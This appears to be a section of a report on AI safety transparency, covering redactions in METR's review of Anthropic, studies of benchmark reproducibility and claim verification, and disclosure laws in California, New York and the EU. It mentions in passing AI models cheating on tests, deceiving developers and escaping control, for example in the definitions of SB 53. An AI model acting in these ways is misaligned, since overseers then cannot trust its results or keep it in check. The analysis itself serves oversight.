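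METR also disclosed that it had planned to verify how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. A redaction mark could not have shown this because there was no finding to redact.

### The case for redacting

Anthropic gave the same two grounds for redacting its 2025 pilot report on sabotage and its sabotage report for Opus 4.6. It said the removed text would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would give away commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. For METR's assessment, it gave a narrower reason, that the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

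The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold a method for getting around biological filters, but it has little bearing on this claim about how fast Anthropic's models improve. Knowing that speed doesn't help anyone make a pathogen.

Commercial secrecy is a stronger reason. METR saw measurements from several stages of training, the amount of computing power in each area and forecasts for a future model, which a competitor could use to decide where to spend its own money. But secrecy can hardly explain the August wording. The figure of 1.97 and the sentence about plausibly exceeding 2 have since become public through METR's work, so Anthropic evidently did not consider them too sensitive by November. They may have been more sensitive in August, but knowing that the estimate was just under 2 seems unlikely to have helped a rival train a better model.

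Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them because the details had commercial value and might help other labs speed up. The second reason is also a safety argument, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing how to make it faster spreads the danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and named AI's role in building its successors as his first concern.

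That argument is plausible for estimates of algorithmic progress, since a rival could use them to learn which lines of research work. It is less convincing for a general description of what might slow Anthropic down, though even that could contain useful hints. Outsiders can't judge this without seeing the redacted text. They also can't separate the safety motive from the commercial one, because the same redactions would protect both the world and Anthropic's lead. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

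An outside opinion on whether each redaction is justified would help. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave all the redacted text to METR and to its internal Stress-Testing Team and asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Readers still couldn't see the text, but reviewers with less interest in hiding it had examined the decisions.

### Cotra's case for public evidence

In September, before METR's assessment came out, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She thinks the science of how people might lose control of AI is too young for evaluators to certify anything. She also thinks AI companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. She concludes that evaluators should spend less effort on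 checking claims and more on producing evidence that others can interpret for themselves. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but not that they had judged every hard question correctly.

She expects three benefits. Companies would learn what their competitors do about safety, in enough detail to try it themselves. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from speed, could take part in setting standards. And everyone could judge whether an evaluator had done a good job.

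The first benefit Cotra wants is for companies to be able to copy one another's methods, which Anthropic redacted this evidence to prevent. The two positions conflict partly because they concern different subjects. Cotra's examples are alignment training and monitoring, where copying would make everybody safer. Her argument is close to its weakest for evidence about what speeds up research, but it would be a mistake to apply Anthropic's reasoning to evidence about monitoring.

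For the second benefit, the public part of METR's report was more useful than the redactions might suggest. Cotra concluded from that report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold. She published this on 6 November, four days before Anthropic said it had met the threshold, though on a different basis. Any careful reader could have made the same comparison between the two documents, but not for AI's share of the acceleration or for the forecasts.

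The redactions weaken the third benefit most. Outsiders can examine METR's analysis of benchmarks, because METR published its ranges and described its alternatives. But METR also relied on evidence that only it and Anthropic had seen, and readers can't tell from the published text whether METR weighed that evidence well or was too lenient or too alarmist.

Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to allow for intellectual property and limited time. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret it about as well as she can, but METR says almost the opposite about its assessment of Anthropic.

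Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, but he was willing to accept them to get the report at all. He also suggests that Congress should read the full version, by subpoena if necessary. Giving legislators confidential access would let someone other than METR weigh the evidence without revealing it to competitors, but it would not help the outside scientists Cotra has in mind.

### Four grades of redaction

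Readers can't recover what is missing from a document, but they can ask how much they know about the gap. That knowledge falls into roughly four grades.

The worst case is a silent omission, where nothing in the text shows that anything is missing. The August report said "not yet by a factor of 2", and Anthropic was privately less sure of this than the sentence suggested. Readers who saw only the public wording might have known that the report had redactions somewhere, but they had no reason to suspect this sentence until they learned of the doubt from METR twelve weeks later.

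A document can omit a lot of evidence without any visible redactions. The section on automated research in the February 2026 Risk Report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on non-public evidence that Anthropic only summarised, including internal research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave that evidence out.

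A marked gap is better because readers at least know there is something to ask about. In the contents list of the same report, section 7.7 reads only "[Appendix redacted]". The entry gives no subject, and readers can't judge the length because the next section begins on the same page. The appendix comes between one on Anthropic's protection levels and one on the security of its model weights, so it may well be about security, though that is a guess.

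A gap with a stated reason comes next. In the two sabotage reports, Anthropic gives general reasons by explaining what kinds of text it removed. A reason is more useful when the developer attaches it to a particular gap. If the developer says only that some passages would help attackers and others are commercially sensitive, readers can't tell which kind a blank paragraph is. The difference matters because a passage that would help an attacker may well describe a weakness in the safeguards, while a trade secret may have nothing to do with how dangerous the model is.

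The best grade is a gap where an outsider has told readers how much the missing material matters. METR's assessment of the research speed-up qualifies because METR told readers which kinds of evidence were missing and that its conclusions depended on them. An outsider can also reassure readers, as METR did for its Frontier Risk Report when it stated that, except where the text noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. Sometimes the outsider can say more about a gap than the developer did. In its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR's (2026) synopsis of Anthropic's argument covered the redactions.

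These grades describe how well readers understand a gap, not how large it is. METR's assessment may be missing more crucial evidence than the February report, and it looks worse because METR disclosed this. Marking it down for that would favour reports that don't disclose what they omit. The reliability of an attestation also depends on how free the outsider is to make it, and METR admits that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

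## How much of the public record can be checked

Redactions affect only a few prominent documents, but outsiders often can't check unredacted test results either, because whoever reported them left out the necessary details. Since late 2025, several research teams have tried to measure how common this is. Some counted benchmark scores, some counted claims and some graded whole companies, so their percentages measure different things and can't be averaged.

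### The path behind a benchmark score

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest count. The project is part of the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation. Its database combines results from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers with descriptions of the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) and basic facts about the models. On 4 June 2026 it held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, contributed by 30 organisations.

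Those totals come from the body of the paper. The abstract gives 101,843 results and 10 interviews with users of evaluations, while the body mostly gives 12 such interviews. Neither difference affects the findings, but anyone quoting the totals should say which part of the paper they used.

A leaderboard usually gives three facts: the model, the benchmark and the score. Reuel and colleagues replace these with a path that has up to five levels:

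1. Family: a group of related benchmarks, such as the MATH family.
2. Composite: an index that combines several benchmarks, if the score belongs to one.
3. Benchmark: one test with its own questions and scoring method, such as MATH-500.
4. Split: a part of that test, such as algebra.
5. Metric: the scoring rule, such as accuracy.

Under this scheme, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" means accuracy on the advanced-maths split of MATH-500, as listed by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The score may be sound, but it covers less than a reader of the short version would assume. Safety tests that cover several kinds of harm have the same problem when their results are reduced to one number. If a model refuses 99% of requests about weapons and 61% of requests about fraud, an average of 80% hides the gap between them.

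The software then computes four signals, one of which is reproducibility. For this signal, it checks whether a result reports the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum number of tokens in an answer. For tests of agents, it also checks for the harness (the software through which the model acts), a plan of the evaluation and its limits. It flags the result if any of these is missing. This is a very low standard, since a result could pass without reporting the random seed, the hardware or the exact prompt.

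Reporting completeness is the average across 28 fields that describe a benchmark, with partial credit for fields that have several parts. Provenance covers who reported a score (the developer, an outsider or both together) and which risks the benchmark relates to.

To check comparability, the software divides the gap between the highest and lowest reported scores by the metric's full range. It flags any result above 0.05, which is a gap of more than five points on a test scored from 0 to 100. The threshold is the same for every benchmark and isn't adjusted for random variation. On a test with 100 questions, six changed answers would trigger a flag, and the same model might well change that many between two runs.

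### What the database shows, and how to misread it

Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric path, 48,698 (96.5%) lack at least one of the fields needed for a rerun. The token limit is missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. All tests of agents lack the evaluation plan and limits.

Developers seem to supply fewer of the basic fields than outsiders do. Reuel and colleagues found 180 cases where both a developer and a third party had reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. On average, the third parties supplied 16.6% of the basic fields and the developers supplied 0.0%.

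A zero across all 180 cases is a little suspicious. Some results were copied into the database automatically from leaderboards, which may list a developer's score without the settings given in the original card. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* says that a blank means "not reported", but "not in the database" would be safer. Anyone who wants to accuse a developer of omitting a setting should check the developer's document first.

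The median benchmark scores 10.7% for completeness of documentation, equivalent to three filled fields out of 28. This low score mostly reflects missing descriptions rather than incomplete ones. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a matching description in the database, so the median benchmark has none. Among the benchmarks that organisations have run on GPT-5, those with a description score 93% and the others 11%.

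Of 49,865 model and benchmark pairs, 98.2% have only one reporter, which is often an outsider rather than the developer. On MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, 383 of 401 models have only third-party results and six have only the developer's. For GPT-5, outsiders reported 186 of 213 results.

Results that come only from developers are most common for tests of agents (15.1%) and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%). The low figure for safety is encouraging, but the categories are rough. An AI model first sorted the benchmarks by name alone, and people then corrected its mistakes. For example, it had filed JudgeBench, which tests how well models grade other models, under law.

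Reuel and colleagues give two figures for how often organisations disagree when they report the same thing. Of the roughly 900 model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporter, 7.2% (about 65) have a gap above the threshold. Of the 181 groups in which different organisations gave scores on the same metric, 51.9% (94) have scores that are too far apart.

The two figures measure different things, although the paper calls them equivalent. The lower one apparently counts a pair as free of disagreement even when it contains no two comparable scores. The higher one better shows how often scores disagree when they can be compared. But 181 groups is a tiny, non-random part of the database, since people may be more likely to retest a score that looks odd.

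Some scores reported for the same model name on the same benchmark differ widely. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 range from 84.7% on LLM Stats to 98.9% on Artificial Analysis. For Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9% and Arcadia Impact 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes and the example doesn't specify which were tested, so the two scores may be for different models. Even then, someone relying on the label alone couldn't tell which score applied to which model.

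The database covers public benchmarks much better than the custom tests in system cards, which is its main limit for safety claims. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, for example, has no leaderboard, and nobody else could have run it. The database also leaves out decisions organisations make before and during a test, such as changing the plan after a pilot run. Reuel and colleagues hope to link to separate records of these decisions, including *Audit Cards*.

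The 96.5% figure is not the share of safety claims that nobody can check. Custom tests could be easier to check, because long system cards often describe the test conditions, or harder, because outsiders rarely have the questions.

### Two studies that start from claims

Two studies presented at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, come closer to the question because they count claims instead of scores.

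In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale based on OECD policy. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, Stanford's public testing project. Mahule rated 38.1% of the claims as well supported and 20.1% as unsubstantiated. Safety claims received the worst ratings, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

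That leaves nearly half of the safety claims, 45.6%, in the middle category, so although only about a quarter are well supported, it would be wrong to call the rest unsupported. Mahule's interval for the overall figure, 33.5% to 42.8%, covers chance variation within this sample. It doesn't measure how well the result would apply to other documents, and a card that a small team uploads to Hugging Face is very different from a 300-page card by Anthropic.

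Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* looked at documents more like those that frontier developers publish. It examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators and found that 21% of the claims, or about 13, could be verified directly using only the information released with them. The most common obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and lack of access to whatever the test needed.

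Chaudhury calls this a proof of concept. With so few claims, chance alone could move the figure by about ten percentage points either way. The study also can't fully distinguish missing evidence from evidence published elsewhere, because it requires information to be released "alongside" a claim. A claim might fail this rule even if a patient reader could find its evidence in an older card.

### Why xAI can score both 14 and 80

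*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded developers' documentation as a whole, starting with documents for five frontier models and 100 Hugging Face cards. These used 947 different section names. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, which makes automatic comparison difficult.

The researchers then drew up a weighted list of topics and used software to search the web for public information about 50 models. Three AI models voted on whether the text for each topic was detailed, merely present or absent. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3. The paper describes the list as having 23 subsections, but its table of them contains 36.

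The biggest losses were on safety. The 50 models lost 148 of a possible 200 points (four per model) on deceptive behaviour, 124 of 200 on hallucinations and 116 of 200 on child safety. Some of the 50 were vision models, so a section on deception may not make much sense for them. The leading developers did better than the rest, with xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scoring around 80%.

xAI's place in that group is surprising, because the same month it tied for last in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual ranking by academics at Stanford and other universities. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and gave xAI 14.

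Both scores can be right because they measure different things at different times. The index covers the whole life of a model, with 34 indicators on inputs such as training data and computing power and 36 on how people use the model after release, while the atlas gives 45% of its weight to critical risks and safety evaluation. Wan and colleagues scored Grok 3, xAI's flagship in May 2025, before the company published its Grok 4 card. The atlas came out in December, and its review of frontier documents used Grok 4.1.

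Twelve of the 13 companies in the index reported tests of what their models could do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and published the results at release. Google was not among them, which is consistent with its late publication of the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three companies published evidence that their mitigations worked, but none made it reproducible.

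Wan and colleagues counted an evaluation as reproducible only if its code and prompts were public. Only IBM met this standard for its risk evaluation. IBM's total score of 95 is the highest in the index's history, but its Granite 3.3 is not the kind of model that people worry might help with a biological weapon. A developer whose tests contain dangerous laboratory questions has a better reason than IBM to keep them private, and the indicator does not account for this.

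The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Companies may well have become more secretive, but the test also got harder. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same. The team wanted to stop giving points for useless disclosures, such as a statement that a language model can generate text.

Scores also depend on companies' cooperation. After seeing their first results, companies clarified or added information, and the average score rose by 9.71 points. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Anthropic did not, so the team compiled Anthropic's report from public sources.

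### Developers and outsiders on social impact

An earlier study led by Reuel, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 183 later sources, most of them by third parties. It graded their coverage of seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental cost, from 0 for nothing to 3 for enough detail to understand the result. Developers averaged 0.72 and third parties 2.62.

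The difference is large, but the method accounts for some of it. The team included only peer-reviewed research papers that evaluated one of the seven topics. It included developers' reports because the developers had released a model, and scored a report zero for every topic it skipped. It might be fairer to compare the best developer reports on bias with the best papers on bias.

The trend within individual companies doesn't have this problem. Meta got the top score for reporting on bias with OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but scored only 1 with Llama 4. Reporting on environmental impact fell across the industry after the third quarter of 2023. Since developers used to publish this information, they presumably still could.

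People at AI developers gave some reasons in interviews. One said companies run such evaluations if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies leave out environmental figures because they don't want to look bad.

These topics are some way from the catastrophic risks that most safety frameworks cover, so the team read evaluations by METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute but left them out of the statistics. Outsiders can test a finished model for bias, but only the developer knows how much computing power it used or how it treated the workers who labelled its data. This finding probably carries over to catastrophic risks. Outsiders can test whether a released model cheats, but they depend on its developer to learn how well the company's internal monitoring works.

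### What a perfect score would prove

Suppose a developer filled in every field and answered every question in these studies. Readers would learn something different from each one.

| Study | What the researchers graded | What a perfect result would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Reuel and colleagues, reproducibility | Two settings per score, more for agents | Someone has the basic settings for a rerun |
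| Reuel and colleagues, completeness | 28 fields about a benchmark | Readers can find out what the benchmark is for |
| Mahule | Support for each claim | The documents offer good support for what they claim |
| Chaudhury | Information released with each claim | Someone could verify every claim directly |
| Mamirov and colleagues | Text on each topic | Something specific is public about every topic |
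| Reuel and colleagues, social impact | Detail on seven topics | Readers can understand the evaluations |
| Wan and colleagues | 100 disclosures | The company disclosed what the team asked for, including code and prompts for its tests |

None of these would establish that a safety claim is true. Anthropic's report on its employee survey contained most of what a checklist would include but still had the wrong count for one of the answers.

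Outsiders can be unable to check even a well-documented claim, such as one about internal monitoring. A result may also be accurate even if the sampling temperature was not recorded.

Even a reproducible score may not support the conclusion drawn from it, as with Heron's score of 41. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, offers a method for working out which claims about a model the evidence supports.

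Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will use high completeness scores for "safetywashing", presenting thorough paperwork as if it were thorough testing. Their website gives no grades or pass marks, partly to discourage this, but they concede that they can't prevent it. The transparency atlas is more open to this misuse because it gives each model a single percentage and has a live dashboard where companies can see their scores rise.

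### Missing reasoning in the 2025 reports

Gathering evidence in one place makes it easier to find, but doesn't supply details that nobody recorded. *Evaluation Cards* gathers results from many sources, and 96.5% of them still lack a basic setting. This is only a partial test, but it suggests that scattered evidence is not the main problem.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, June 2025) argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually published strong test results and concluded that the models were safe enough, without explaining how the results led to that conclusion. Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website on what AI companies do about safety. The models are long out of date, but the cases show how a report can leave out this explanation.

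OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. It reported giving o3 four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did so well on the first that OpenAI thought the test was nearly too easy to be useful, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. These results seem to suggest that o3 was dangerous. OpenAI may have had good reasons for thinking otherwise, but it didn't give them.

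Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet consistently help people through the key stages of making a biological weapon. It published results from six multiple-choice tests but no human scores for comparison, so readers couldn't tell whether the company thought the model was less capable than an expert, or thought it was safe even if it was more capable. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 4 to be below its threshold of concern for biological weapons. It mentioned thresholds for many individual tests, but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests its judgment was based on.

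The hacking results had similar gaps. OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70% of a set of professional-level challenges without using the internet, but OpenAI didn't say what score would have worried it. Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, two of which Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten. Google DeepMind's scores were low enough to be reassuring, but the company also gave no threshold.

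In most of these cases, the same document contained the result and the conclusion but no explanation of how they were connected. Even a perfect archive wouldn't have helped, because it wouldn't have contained that explanation either.

Stein-Perlman also thought the companies were underestimating their models' abilities because of poor elicitation, meaning that they didn't get the best performance out of them. Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, whereas METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic noted that the scores weren't directly comparable but didn't explain why. When other researchers reran some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, one score rose from 5% to 100%.

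The number of attempts also makes a big difference. A model that succeeds on 10% of tries has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research, then allowed several attempts and reported about 0.72. The higher figure is more realistic only if a user could easily recognise the good attempt.

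No comment under the post is marked as a reply from one of the companies. One commenter defended high thresholds, arguing that these tests don't require long memory or learning on the job, so a model can do well on them and still be of little use to an attacker. That argument is reasonable, and the companies could have put this kind of explanation in their reports. The same commenter agreed that Anthropic's silence about its reasoning was a problem.

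The scattering of information across documents did matter in one of his examples. For Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had written that LAB-Bench, a biology test, had become too easy for its results to rule out danger. Anthropic did not repeat or mention this in the Claude 4 report, so only someone who remembered the older document would have known to discount the test. Disagreements between testers are similarly easy to miss, because a reader who sees one leaderboard can't tell that another has a very different score.

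By 2026 developers had made more of their reasoning public, at least for some risks. Anthropic numbered the claims in its August Risk Report, and Google listed its key assumptions for Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's February report also named the employee survey as its main evidence on automated research, so METR could criticise the survey.

That is an improvement on "remained below the thresholds", but it concerns misalignment and AI research, while Stein-Perlman was most worried about biology and hacking. In those areas, what companies have to explain has changed. A follow-up post on the same forum in August 2025 was titled "AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing". Once a company stops arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous, it has to explain why its filters are good enough rather than why a high biology score is harmless.

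Independent readers of the 2026 documents, including Samadi and Cotra, are still not satisfied. Stein-Perlman had asked companies to say what would change their minds, which he thought should be easy. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises an argument but doesn't name the decisive tests far in advance. Readers may therefore get a good explanation of why a model passed without ever learning what result would have made it fail.

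## What the law makes public and what it lets companies file privately

Until recently, developers decided how much of their reasoning to publish, but laws now partly determine this. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The White House also has a voluntary agreement with six companies. All four lead companies to produce documents, but the public will see only some of them.

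### What California requires at release

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that trains efficiently could build a very capable model below that threshold, which the law wouldn't cover. The state's Department of Technology must review the definition of a covered model every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The law's strictest requirements apply to large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

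A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must include basic information such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and anything else they did to follow their own safety framework. Developers can include all of this in a system card instead of publishing a separate report.

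SB 53 makes it harder to delay a model card by calling a release a preview. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available for others to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. That exception can cover test access, but it would be hard to apply to a preview that the public uses for ordinary work. If Google released a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro as a public preview today, and the model was above the computing threshold, a card published weeks later would probably be late. Developers have more freedom with updates, because their own frameworks describe how they decide when a change is substantial enough to need a new report.

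SB 53 requires developers to publish much less than the six parts of a complete safety claim. A developer must summarise its assessments and results, but the law doesn't specifically require it to identify the snapshot it tested or say whether the safeguards were on. The law also sets no minimum level of detail for a summary. The developer of the hypothetical Heron might comply by writing that it had assessed biological risk under its framework and found the risk below its threshold, without giving the score of 41.

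The rule on outside evaluators is just as loose. A large developer must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", but it need not hire any. If it does, it need not name them, publish their findings, or disclose what access they had and who could edit their text. The enacted law also doesn't require yearly outside audits. One version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, giving the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a 2025 bill analysis by the California Assembly.

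The advocacy group ARI objects to this gap in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that without strong outside verification the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It quotes a warning from the expert report California commissioned on frontier AI that "transparency alone is insufficient". That seems right, since an official who reads only a developer's summary is unlikely to notice an error like the miscounted survey answer.

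The law also covers fewer dangers than many system cards do. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The list doesn't include AI that speeds up AI research, so a developer could leave a claim about research speed, such as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", out of its transparency report unless the developer treats faster research as a route to one of the listed harms.

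The law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage it, whether in system cards, launch posts, or interviews. It excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's survey miscount would probably not count as material, because METR didn't think it changed the overall risk. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

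### What California lets developers withhold

Developers can redact the documents they publish to comply with SB 53 where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. They must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

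That is better than some existing practice. For example, Anthropic's February Risk Report contains the entry "[Appendix redacted]" with no description or reason attached. Whether the rule covers that report depends on whether Anthropic published it to comply with SB 53, and a general explanation elsewhere might satisfy the rule.

The rule has two larger limits. Because the law requires only summaries, a developer can leave out a troubling detail without redacting anything, and so doesn't have to explain the omission. The rule also covers only documents that the developer publishes. When Anthropic required redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed-up, METR was the publisher, so readers had to rely on METR's agreement with Anthropic to learn what was missing.

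Keeping the full text for five years preserves evidence for an investigation, but SB 53 doesn't require the developer to show that text to a regulator or an evaluator. It also doesn't require the developer to keep old versions of a transparency report online or list corrections. But if a large developer makes a material change to its safety framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

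Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The state's public records law doesn't apply to these summaries. SB 53 doesn't require a public report on a model that a company uses only internally, such as Anthropic's Model 2. Anthropic chose to describe Model 2 publicly, but another company could tell only the office about such a model.

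Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office, usually within 15 days. These reports are confidential too, although the office must produce an anonymised annual report on them from 2027. The definition of an incident is narrow, covering catastrophic harm, certain failures that cause death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Based on the published facts, the four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 appear to fall outside this definition.

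Employees are another possible source. A developer can't stop staff who work on these risks from telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a serious danger or a violation of the law. Their reports are also exempt from public records requests.

### Anthropic's second framework

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it presents as the framework SB 53 requires. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major developer to publish such a plan. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, along with Anthropic's safeguards and its response to incidents.

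Anthropic also has its older Responsible Scaling Policy, so readers looking up "Anthropic's safety framework" need to know which of the two they want.

Anthropic's separation of its compliance framework from its Responsible Scaling Policy may matter legally. A large developer violates SB 53 if it fails to comply with its own "frontier AI framework". If that term covers only the compliance framework, Anthropic could break a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy without violating this part of the law, though a misleading statement about keeping the promise might still be a violation. A company can promise more in a separate voluntary policy if it doesn't risk a penalty for every missed detail. But anyone who cites a commitment should say which document it comes from.

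### The EU's model report

The EU relies more on private disclosure than California does. California requires companies to publish transparency reports, while the EU AI Act has them make similar disclosures directly to regulators, according to the US law firm DWT (2025). The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Some models therefore need the fuller EU safety documentation without counting as frontier models in California.

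The details are in the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign that month. Companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means.

A company that signs the safety chapter must write a Safety and Security Model Report and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report is due by the time the company puts the model on the EU market, although a company acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it sends an interim version. The code asks for much of what public system cards often lack:

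- the versions of the model on the market or in internal use, and how their risks and safeguards differ
- why the developer considers the risk acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- available reports from independent evaluators, or a justification if none took part
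- a changelog for each update, with a version number and date.

Stein-Perlman complained in 2025 that developers didn't say what would change their minds. The conditions in the model report come close to providing this information. The samples would also help the AI Office notice when a model had cheated on a test or misunderstood it, which a score alone might not reveal.

The AI Office receives all this without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A summary need only describe the risk assessment results and safeguards at a high level. If no summary appears, an outsider can't easily tell whether the company broke its commitment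 or decided that a summary was unnecessary.

Since August, the Commission has had enforcement powers to demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access that may extend to source code. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's private record is more detailed than California's, and it is also easier for a regulator to check because SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power to test a developer's claims.

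### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), in the New York State Senate's online code, gives the effective date as 1 January 2027, so the law imposes no duties yet.

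The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) closely follows California's law. Both have the same required contents for the transparency report, permitted reasons for redaction, duty to describe and justify redactions, and five-year retention period. New York also lets developers use a system card, and one card could presumably satisfy both states.

The main differences are in enforcement. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the confidential summaries about internal use every three months, unless it agrees to another schedule. Large developers must also file a statement disclosing their ownership and contacts, and renew it at least every two years. The office will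 publish a list of the developers that have filed.

The office can also consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It could ask for a version number on every transparency report, or a list of corrections, without waiting for the legislature, but it's not yet known whether it will.

The act has a faulty reference of its own. It exempts reports on internal use "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one" from public disclosure, but the duty to send those summaries is in section 1422. The error is probably left over from reorganising California's text. The intention is fairly clear, because the act elsewhere calls for confidential submission, but a lawyer seeking the summaries might argue that the exemption doesn't cover them.

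### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page accord with four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding.

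It originally had no dates. The companies agreed to some in early December. Stan (2026) lists them from a White House statement in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and will aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

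The accord's reports go to the board, and neither Mascellino nor Stan mentions a duty to publish them. A company could announce in January that it has an independent auditor and never publish what the auditor found. The words "auditor or evaluator" may also let companies count arrangements they already have.

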